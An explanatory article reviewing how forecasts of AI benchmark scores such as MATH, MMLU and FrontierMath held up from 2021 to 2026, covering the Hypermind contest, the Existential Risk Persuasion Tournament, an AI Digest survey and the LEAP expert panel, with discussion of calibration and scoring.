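# Did forecasters underestimate AI progress? How forecasts of AI benchmark scores have held up since 2021

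## The 2021 forecasts of AI test scores and their first scoring in 2022

AI developers measure their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A system's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Since 2021, several groups have paid or invited people to predict these scores months or years ahead, then compared the predictions with the results. Many people use such forecasts to guess how soon AI will match human abilities, so if the forecasters underestimated AI progress, the size and cause of the error matter.

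Two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, come up repeatedly. For MATH, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions and kept 5,000 of them for testing. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble plus three identical yellow ones, and the test-taker works out how many different pairs he can pick (seven). Only the final answer counts. MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which blind guessing earns 25%. In one physics question, a solid disk rolls down a slope without slipping, and the test-taker picks the fraction of its kinetic energy that is rotational (a third).

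Forecasters of AI test scores assign probabilities to the whole range of possible results instead of naming one. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley machine-learning researcher behind the earliest of these forecasting contests, describes this practice in *Forecasting AI overview*. Half the probability lies on each side of the median, and 5% lies above the 95th percentile. A result above the median is weak evidence that a forecaster guesses low. It happens half the time to a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 10% events happen 10% of the time, and every time to one who always guesses low, so it favours "guesses low" by at most two to one. A result above the 95th percentile, called a tail miss, is stronger evidence. It should happen to a calibrated forecaster only once in twenty forecasts, so it favours "guesses low" by up to twenty to one.

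### The contest on Hypermind

Steinhardt's research group opened its contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, and took entries until the end of September. The contest covered four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, both of which Steinhardt co-authored. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what people are doing with objects in short video clips. In the fourth, a robustness test, an adversary slightly alters small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset to fool the classifier. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would have reached on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

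Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 across the four dates, with more of the money on the later ones. Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70, so the prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, which is a small incentive.

Hypermind pays forecasters using something close to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by stating exactly what they believe. The simplest example is the Brier score for a yes-or-no event, which gives a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes q but states p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected penalty is smallest at p = q. The same principle applies to forecasts of whole probability distributions. Paying from a shared pot distorts the incentive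 a little, since one person's gain is another's loss. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, complained that this discouraged people from explaining their reasoning to each other.

When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The crowd's forecasts were 12.7% for June 2022, about 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The 2025 forecast surprised Steinhardt, who had expected MATH to stay hard for years and wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He decided that the forecasters were probably right and raised his expectations for AI progress over the next four years. Lifland predicted slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU.

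These doubts were reasonable. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that they estimated, by extrapolation, that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to reach 40%. GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10¹¹. Having the models write out their steps before answering lowered their accuracy. Humans found the test hard too. Of six university students who each had an hour to solve twenty problems, the weakest scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

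With hindsight, one result in the same paper pointed the other way. A tiny model first trained on a big collection of maths exercises did about as well as a model 130 times its size without that training, so the right training text could make up for a very large difference in scale.

### What had happened by June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Place in the forecast distribution |
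|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | above the forecast, inside the interval |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% | below the forecast, inside the interval |

Three of the four results came in above the forecast, which on its own is almost no evidence of underestimation, because a calibrated crowd would see three or more out of four about 31% of the time. Two results also fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, which is stronger evidence. If the four results were independent, a calibrated crowd would see two or more outside those intervals only about 5% of the time. They weren't fully independent, because MATH and MMLU both measure language models, so a good year for language models raises both scores. Still, the 5% figure is,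 if anything, too favorable to the crowd, since both results lay well past the edge of the interval.

Steinhardt found the robustness result worrying because he took it as a sign that safety properties were advancing more slowly than capabilities. But a shortfall of 3.8 points, which the forecasters had allowed for, is weak evidence of that.

On MMLU the forecast was out of date within months. In December 2021, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) reported in *Scaling Language Models* that DeepMind's model Gopher scored 60.0%, already above the crowd's forecast for June 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been building models too big and training them on too little text. Their DeepMind model, Chinchilla, was much smaller than Gopher but trained on four times as much data, and in March 2022 it scored 67.6%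 (Steinhardt's tally has 67.5%). They pointed out that Chinchilla had beaten even the contest's forecast for June 2023, 63.4%.

### Minerva, and the verdict a day earlier

The MATH score came from one model, Minerva, which Google made public on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how they started from PaLM, Google's general language model, and trained it further on 17.5 billion tokens (word fragments) from web pages containing formulas and 21 billion from scientific papers. They removed the web formatting but kept the mathematical notation intact.

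At test time, they showed the model four solved problems and then the new one, and it wrote out a solution ending in a final answer. The largest model did this 64 times per problem, with some randomness, and they kept the most common final answer. Majority voting helps because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so the wrong answers vary.

PaLM with 540 billion parameters, three times the size of GPT-3, scored 8.8%. Extra training on technical text added about 25 points, bringing it to 33.6% with a single attempt per problem, and voting added about 17 more, bringing it to 50.3%. Even the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored 25.4% with voting, double what the crowd had forecast for the best system in the world, so size was not the bottleneck.

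Lewkowycz and colleagues tested whether Minerva was just remembering answers. They searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for 100 problems that the middle-sized version had solved with high agreement, and found none of them. They also reworded twenty problems or changed the numbers, and accuracy showed no clear drop. In a sample of correct answers, about 8% rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning, and excluding such answers would lower the score only slightly.

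The result depended on the closing date, though. Lewkowycz and colleagues list 6.9% as the best published MATH score before theirs, the same figure as in 2021. By that account, the best score had not risen in ten months, and if the question had closed on 29 June, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have looked somewhat too optimistic.

*A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems* (Drori, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made a rival claim of 81.1%, and put the previous record at 8.8%, which is still below the forecast. If that score counted, the crowd had missed by far more than Minerva's result suggests, and before Minerva existed. But Drori and colleagues tested 90 sampled questions, none from geometry, rather than the 5,000-problem test set. They had OpenAI's Codex model write a program for each problem and then ran it. When a program gave a wrong answer, they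 added a similar solved example to the prompt and tried again, up to five times, which requires the answer key. They report 72.2% without the retries, so the key explains only a small part of the gap. The bigger issue is whether the model should be allowed to use a computer algebra system. *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022), a critique from New York University, mainly objects that the symbolic algebra package SymPy did the solving, and that calling this the work of a neural network is misleading. Steinhardt scored the contest at 50.3%, so the 81.1% evidently didn't count.

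A different closing date would only have delayed the miss on MATH. Minerva's score was also far above the crowd's forecasts of 21% for June 2023 and 31% for June 2024, and it was within two points of the forecast for 2025. The published record of 6.9% was out of date even before Minerva appeared. Lewkowycz and colleagues ran davinci-002, then OpenAI's newest public model, under the same conditions as Minerva, and it scored 19.1%. Anyone with an account could have got that result in the weeks before 30 June, but it hadn't been published. When publication lags like this, a forecaster who predicts what systems can do will score worse for a while than one who predicts what will have been published.

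The closing date does affect how much we can conclude from the gap between 50.3 and 12.7. People cite it as the great forecasting failure of 2022, but the same forecasts would have looked fine if the question had closed a day earlier. The MMLU miss is smaller, but it would have been a miss with any closing date from March 2022 onward.

### Were the forecasters just bad?

Steinhardt raised this possibility himself. He noted that the pay was low, that the participants might have been better at geopolitics than at AI, and that Hypermind's interface capped the width of the distributions on some questions. The cap is the most serious of these problems. If a forecaster's best guess was 57% but they were very unsure, and the interface didn't let them enter a wide enough distribution, a result in the tail would reflect the software's limit rather than the forecaster's overconfidence.

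Lifland had objected to the cap in 2021, and estimated after the results came in how much it had mattered. It mattered little for MATH, where Lifland hadn't used the full width allowed. Lifland called that forecast "quite poor" and thought it 90% likely that 50.3% would have landed above the 95th percentile even with a better interface. For MMLU, Lifland saw a 40% chance that a freer interface would have brought the result inside the 90% interval, and thought the same might be true of the crowd. The miss on MATH therefore depends on the closing date and hardly at all on the software. MMLU would have been a miss even with a different closing date, but might not have been with different software.

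Lifland had a good forecasting record. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland reports a Brier score of 0.23 against a median of 0.301 for others (lower is better), but says the gap is a bit inflated because the questions included some where the crowd looked badly wrong. Lifland also ranked first overall on the forecasting site INFER, where Lifland's team, Samotsvety Forecasting, won its first two seasons.

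Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety around $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. He had picked them for their record and their interest in AI, and they used a tool that didn't limit the shape of their distribution, so most of the excuses for a low forecast don't apply. Their 75th percentile for 2026 was about 50%, which means they gave roughly a one-in-four chance that any system would match Minerva's 2022 score by then.

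The best score on a benchmark can only go up, so one in four is the highest probability they could consistently have given to 50% by June 2022. The real figure was presumably far lower, as Steinhardt argued, because the four extra years must add some probability. But nobody asked them about 2022, and a result at the 75th percentile is not an extreme miss. The check is also less independent than it looks, because Lifland was on the team. It does rule out the explanation that Hypermind simply recruited the wrong people and that better forecasters would have predicted the result. Steinhardt later wrote that the Hypermind group seemed not very good at AI questions, or not to be trying very hard, but that the strong AI-focused forecasters he used as a check were also surprised. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), an invited talk later that year, he still judged that progress had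 been much faster than predicted.

He also claimed that the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the crowd. No researchers had registered predictions, so he inferred this from his own expectations. The crowd had expected faster progress than he did, and he had expected somewhat faster progress than most of his colleagues (some of his students thought much faster), so he concluded that the crowd would have beaten most of his colleagues. He added that at least one person had told his group that MATH was a pointless dataset because it was so far beyond what models could do. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he still offered the point about experts "anecdotally".

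The MATH paper, which Steinhardt wrote with seven others, gives some support to his claim about the median researcher. It said that bigger versions of the models of the day would not solve the test in the foreseeable future. Taken literally, this held up rather well, as PaLM scored only 8.8%. The paper also said that large gains would need new algorithmic ideas, and here it seems to have overestimated the difficulty, since most of the later gain came from training on better text and taking the most common answer from 64 attempts. But people who have just built a hard test are not a random sample of their field, and someone at Google presumably expected Minerva to do well. The claim about the median researcher is plausible, but nobody has shown it to be true.

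### The forecasts for June 2025

The contest's last date was 30 June 2025. Hypermind collected revised forecasts in 2022, but the original 2021 forecasts are the harder test because they were made almost four years ahead.

The crowd had forecast 52% on MATH, with a range of roughly 40% to 60% that the interface may have narrowed. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had put a similar question to the forecasting site Metaculus, and it resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. That score may not cover all 5,000 test problems, because by then developers often ran only MATH-500, a subset of 500, on which the best scores in 2025 were 97.3% or higher. The distinction hardly matters for judging the forecast, which was about 43 points too low. If the 500 problems are a fair sample, chance in selecting them would usually move a score that high by less than a point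 either way.

By mid-2025, the best models scored above 90% on MMLU, passing the 89.8% that the benchmark's creators had estimated for human experts. In 2021, the crowd forecast 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. A straight line through those two forecasts reaches 76% in June 2025. The forecasters didn't give that figure themselves, but it suggests a miss of about 14 points. Differences in points make misses look smaller near the top of the scale, where scores have little room to rise. A model scoring 76% would get 24 questions in a hundred wrong, while the best models got fewer than ten wrong.

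## Forecasts made in 2022 and scored in 2023 and 2025

On 17 July 2022, a little over two weeks after Minerva, Steinhardt published his own predictions for MATH and MMLU and his reasoning. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, he compared his predictions with the best results up to 30 June 2023 and also scored two crowds' forecasts on the same questions.

Accuracy on MATH had reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had slightly overestimated progress. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had raised the MMLU record to 86.4%, his 66th percentile, so he had slightly underestimated progress there. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day were slightly higher than his, which made them a bit worse on MATH and a bit better on MMLU. He judged that the crowd had narrowly beaten him, because his miss on MMLU was larger than his miss on MATH.

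Hypermind's forecasters had four more weeks than Steinhardt, until 14 August, and could read his predictions first. They did well on MATH, where their distribution was narrower than his and still contained the result. The MMLU result landed far outside their distribution, their second tail miss on that benchmark in two years. Steinhardt had warned of this in his July post, when Hypermind's median for June 2023 was 72.5%. He estimated that merely combining the methods behind Chinchilla and Minerva, both already public, would give 74.2%.

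One Hypermind forecaster thought the traders there knew less about AI, and suspected that showing them the current record lowered their forecasts. The forecaster had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Insiders therefore already knew about at least some of the progress that outsiders failed to predict.

Two questions are too few to show much about a forecaster's skill. Both results fell in the middle half of Steinhardt's distributions, which would happen to a calibrated forecaster only a quarter of the time. He did well, but a forecaster whose distributions were far too wide would get this result more often. He therefore also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons.

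He had listed several possible sources of improvement on MATH. Better ways of choosing among a model's many answers might add 8 points, or as many as 25. More training on technical text might add about 5, and better prompting for step-by-step solutions 3 to 5. A model with Chinchilla's balance of size and data might add 4, and a larger model a couple more. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. His median forecast was higher than that implies because he also looked at overall trends.

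The 69.6% came from OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-4 further on mathematical text. Steinhardt roughly guessed that GPT-4's size contributed 5 points, its balance of size and data 4, and its larger training set 2. He credited another 8 to a step the researchers had meant only as formatting, in which they had the model write solutions line by line, kept the ones with correct answers and trained it on those. He subtracted 1 because the model saw less specialised maths text than Minerva had. The total is 18 points, and the actual rise was 19. These are guesses about a model whose details OpenAI kept secret, but most of the items had been on his earlier list. He admitted he had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data.

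The same researchers had a better way of choosing among answers, which added about 10 more points. It didn't count because they had trained it on data that the forecasting rules excluded. If it had counted, the result would have been close to 80% and probably above Steinhardt's median, so whether his small error on MATH was an overestimate or an underestimate depends on the rule about training data.

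He ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal at the top and Hypermind at the bottom. He placed two groups from a separate, much larger exercise in between, with the AI experts ahead of the superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), its organisers wanted to bring together superforecasters and domain experts, two groups with different claims to knowledge about the future. They recruited 169 people, between 80 and 90 in each group. Most of the superforecasters had earned the title in earlier tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, on questions such as who would win a foreign election. The domain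 experts worked on AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or related subjects.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words.

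Everyone forecast the big risks, such as human extinction from AI or nuclear war by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, including the AI benchmarks, and could answer more. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive explanations. Accuracy is hard to reward when the answer won't be known until 2100, if ever. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which proposes tournaments of this kind, notes that debates about these risks tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh conflicting claims. For the long-run questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think hard, but it can't correct an error that everyone shares.

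Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. That finding is mainly about the long-run risks. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the short-run questions had too few initial forecasts to measure convergence, and called this a flaw of the project.

### What missing one paper did to a forecast

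For MATH, though, the initial forecasts are available, and the superforecasters changed theirs a lot. They made their initial forecasts around July 2022, just after Google published Minerva, and their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%.

The record was already 50.3%, so with this upper limit the superforecasters had in effect given a one-in-twenty chance to a further rise of more than about five points over two years. Anyone who knew about Minerva would have given a higher chance. The limit would have seemed generous to someone who thought the record was still 6.9%, because it allowed for a rise of 48 points.

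By the final stage, around October, their 95th percentile had risen to between 90% and 95%. At least one participant had read Steinhardt's account of the 2022 results by then and wrote, "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!"

The AI experts' first forecasts weren't nearly as low. Steinhardt acknowledges that they may have heard about Minerva in time, and that some superforecasters may have run out of time in the first stage. If the first explanation is right, the experts still deserve most of the credit, because hearing about important papers the week they come out is a large part of the value of domain knowledge here. But the gap between the groups in July would then be weak evidence of who reasoned better from the same facts.

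Steinhardt couldn't score the final XPT forecasts in 2023 because the organisers had asked about 2024 and 2030. In place of actual results, he used Metaculus's August 2023 forecasts for 2024, which were made with an extra year of information. If an XPT group's distribution was good, Metaculus should have given about a 5% chance of a result above the group's 95th percentile.

| Group | MATH: chance of a result above the group's 95th percentile | MMLU: the same |
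|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | no figure given |

The AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, close to Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was lower, at 95% compared with his 97.5%. He attributed the difference to practice, because most novices make their intervals too narrow.

A weakness of this method is that it treats one crowd's opinion as the correct answer. However, Metaculus had done well in the previous round, and a wider check published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found no overall bias in a Metaculus tournament on AI. Early scoring is also harder on low forecasts than on high ones, because a record can pass a low forecast long before the deadline, but a forecast can't be shown to be too high until the deadline.

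Metaculus's August 2023 medians, which stood in for the actual results, were around 90% for both benchmarks. This was too low for MATH, where the question Barnett wrote for the site resolved at 94.8%. That result was just inside the AI experts' 95th percentile and probably just outside the superforecasters'.

### The scoring of 2025

The tournament's organisers published their own scoring in September 2025, when 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. These were MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a multiple-choice test about passages several thousand words long) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI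 systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These percentages are easy to misread. Olympiad gold either happens or doesn't, so 2.3% means the superforecasters thought it would almost certainly take longer. But nobody gives a noticeable probability to a benchmark score of exactly 87.3%, so a figure like 9.3% must be the probability of a range of scores, and it depends on how wide that range is. Suppose a forecaster spreads their probability evenly between scores of 60% and 90%, and the result is 82%. The same forecast gives a probability of 17% to a range of 80% to 85%, and 33% to a range of 80% to 90%.

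So a good forecast can still get a low number. A calibrated forecaster who divides their probability evenly among ten ranges will give 10% to whatever happens. The number also doesn't show whether the result was above or below what people expected, but the institute said that the language models scored significantly higher than participants had anticipated. On MATH, the AI experts' 95th percentile was 95%, so they gave a result of 94.8% or higher only about a 5% chance. The 21.4% in the table must therefore refer to something broader, such as a range that extends well below 94.8%, or else the organisers accepted a lower score than Metaculus did.

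Comparing the two groups is safer, because the same range applies to both. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters. Multiplied together, those ratios favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one. That would be strong evidence if the four results were independent, but they all depended on how good language models became in the same three years, so the true figure is probably much lower. The experts did not foresee this progress either, as they gave Olympiad gold only a one-in-twelve chance.

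### Accuracy across all 38 questions

The experts' lead disappears when all the resolved questions are counted: according to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. An earlier review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, had found surprisingly few studies comparing the two groups, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals also performed similarly.

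Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, so they weren't underestimating technological progress in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

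The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Part of their lead on AI may therefore come from a general tendency of specialists to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI in these years. Knowing the research better would also explain the lead, and four AI results are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

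Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

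Assuming "no change" is still not a good rule for AI benchmarks. On MATH, it would have given a forecast of 50.3% for 2024. Extending the trend on MATH isn't straightforward either, since a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 records passes 100% before the end of 2023.

### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

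Even if the people who foresaw faster AI progress were both more accurate and more worried, as one might expect, the test could hardly have detected it. It measured accuracy over all 38 questions, and forecasting hydrogen prices well is little evidence that someone understands AI. The two groups had also agreed on many of the short-run questions while disagreeing about the risks, so those questions could do little to show which group was right.

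A follow-up project suggests that better questions might not have helped much. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best of these would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Both sides thought powerful AI would very likely arrive by 2100 and disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards and how soon.

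### Did the participants know enough about AI?

Some participants complained about the quality of the tournament. One said that the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster although they weren't one, and that only about a third of their group joined the discussions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many of the others suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and thought that the organisers had spread the debate too thinly, over 59 questions. People with complaints are more likely to post comments, so these accounts may not be typical.

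Karger's reply is based on the follow-up project, whose participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. By the end they largely understood each other's arguments but had hardly converged, and Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have changed that. This is a reasonable defence of the finding that the disagreement about risk is deep, but not of the benchmark forecasts, which came from the original tournament, where people divided their time among dozens of topics.

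The critics have the better case on the benchmarks, at least about the superforecasters. The superforecasters had evidently missed a paper, and their upper limit for MATH rose by more than 30 points within a few months of it. But lack of knowledge can't explain the whole underestimate, because the AI experts started from higher forecasts and still gave the four outcomes an average probability of only about one in four. Everyone also stopped forecasting on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

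## Forecasts made from late 2024 to early 2026

In December 2024, the publication AI Digest opened a survey on how AI would do in 2025. Anyone could take part, and most of the 421 respondents found it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the answers, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

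Respondents predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems. The starting code scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1, so a model that beats the expert scores above 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software issues from Python projects. Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld uses simple computer tasks such as duplicating slides. FrontierMath consists of original problems that can take a research mathematician hours or days.

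| Benchmark | Record at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two benchmarks have two starting records because OpenAI announced its o3 model in late December, while people were still answering.

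These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. Four of the five results were above the median forecast, two of them only just, and with well-calibrated forecasts four or more would be above it about 19% of the time. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the result, and on average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges did. That is good calibration, but the ranges were all for the same five results, so many of them would have missed together if AI had progressed slightly faster that year.

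AI Digest's respondents had an easier task than forecasters in the 2021 contest because the results were only a year away. AI Digest also showed them the current records, so they didn't have to find new papers on their own, whereas the superforecasters of 2022 had to find out about Minerva themselves.

The clearest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Based on respondents' written explanations, Epoch AI thought that they hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and had expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Respondents guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified. Many reasoned that companies were working hard on this test and that scores usually climb fast once they pass the halfway mark.

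The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it, so the two errors roughly cancelled. Forecasters on Metaculus overreacted more. The 15 who answered *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), presumably after o3, had a median of 65.7%, and the result was well below 52%, the bottom of their middle range.

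The same respondents did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, growing two to three times a year, as many of them assumed, would have brought revenue to at most about $19 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

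Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate.

### LEAP and the choice of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, started a more eminent panel, known as LEAP, in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys.

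The median LEAP expert forecast a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, checked its forecasts fourteen months later. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports forecasting a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The record was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecast. The best system had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

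The AI Digest respondents therefore forecast a higher FrontierMath score than Todd did, for a date a year earlier and with about eight months' less information. If Todd's forecast was higher than most of the LEAP panel's, the typical panellist was even further off. On this benchmark at least, the AI Digest respondents, a self-selected and fairly junior group who followed AI closely, were far more accurate than the LEAP panellists, who were chosen for their eminence.

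LEAP's forecasts were too low on other measures too. Most panellists expected AI to be 80% reliable by the end of 2026 on software tasks that take a person three hours, and Todd says it reached that level in April. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd puts the figure at $100 billion by July. Todd's own five forecasts did better, with three within the stated range and two much too low. But Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and scoring LEAP this early is again more likely to expose forecasts that were too low than ones that were too high.

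The superforecasters weren't always the most cautious group. ForecastBench compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of people, and in February 2026 the median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. The institute called them the most bullish group on this question, but Good Judgment, the company that certifies many superforecasters, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report supports a very different conclusion. By July, the institute was saying that AI had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters, as de Neufville (2026) recounts in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

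### Two versions of FrontierMath

FrontierMath scores from these years need careful comparison because the benchmark has changed. It originally had three tiers of difficulty, and Epoch AI added a harder fourth in the summer of 2025. AI Digest's and LEAP's questions both concerned the first three tiers, but the versions of the benchmark differ. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a major update on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores on the new version are consistently higher.

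Epoch AI corrected 123 of the roughly 300 problems in the first three tiers and dropped five more. In the extreme case that all 128 had wrong answers in the key, a model that solved every problem would have scored about 57% on the old version, so no model could have reached LEAP's 75%. The best model's 40.7% in late 2025 would mean it was already solving about 71% of the problems with correct answers in the key. The real effect is probably smaller, but some of the jump from 40% to 94% came from repairs to the test.

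Even so, the low forecasts for 2026 were too low. The best score at the end of 2025 was on the old version, and it passed Todd's forecast a year early.

### Why forecasts run low near the bottom of the scale

Part of the problem is that benchmark scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. As a system steadily improves, its score rises slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Todd says the earlier forecasts didn't account for this enough, and that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

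One way to allow for both ends of the scale is to use odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 2% the odds are 2 to 98. If they double at regular intervals, the score goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. If a forecaster sees the first two steps and keeps adding three or four points, the forecasts will soon be far too low. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), called log-odds, turns each doubling into a step of equal size.

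AI's score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025. In log-odds, that is a rise from −3.89 to −0.38, or about 3.5. Another rise of 3.5 during 2026 would bring the log-odds to 3.1, or a score of 96%, close to the 94% that AI had reached by September.

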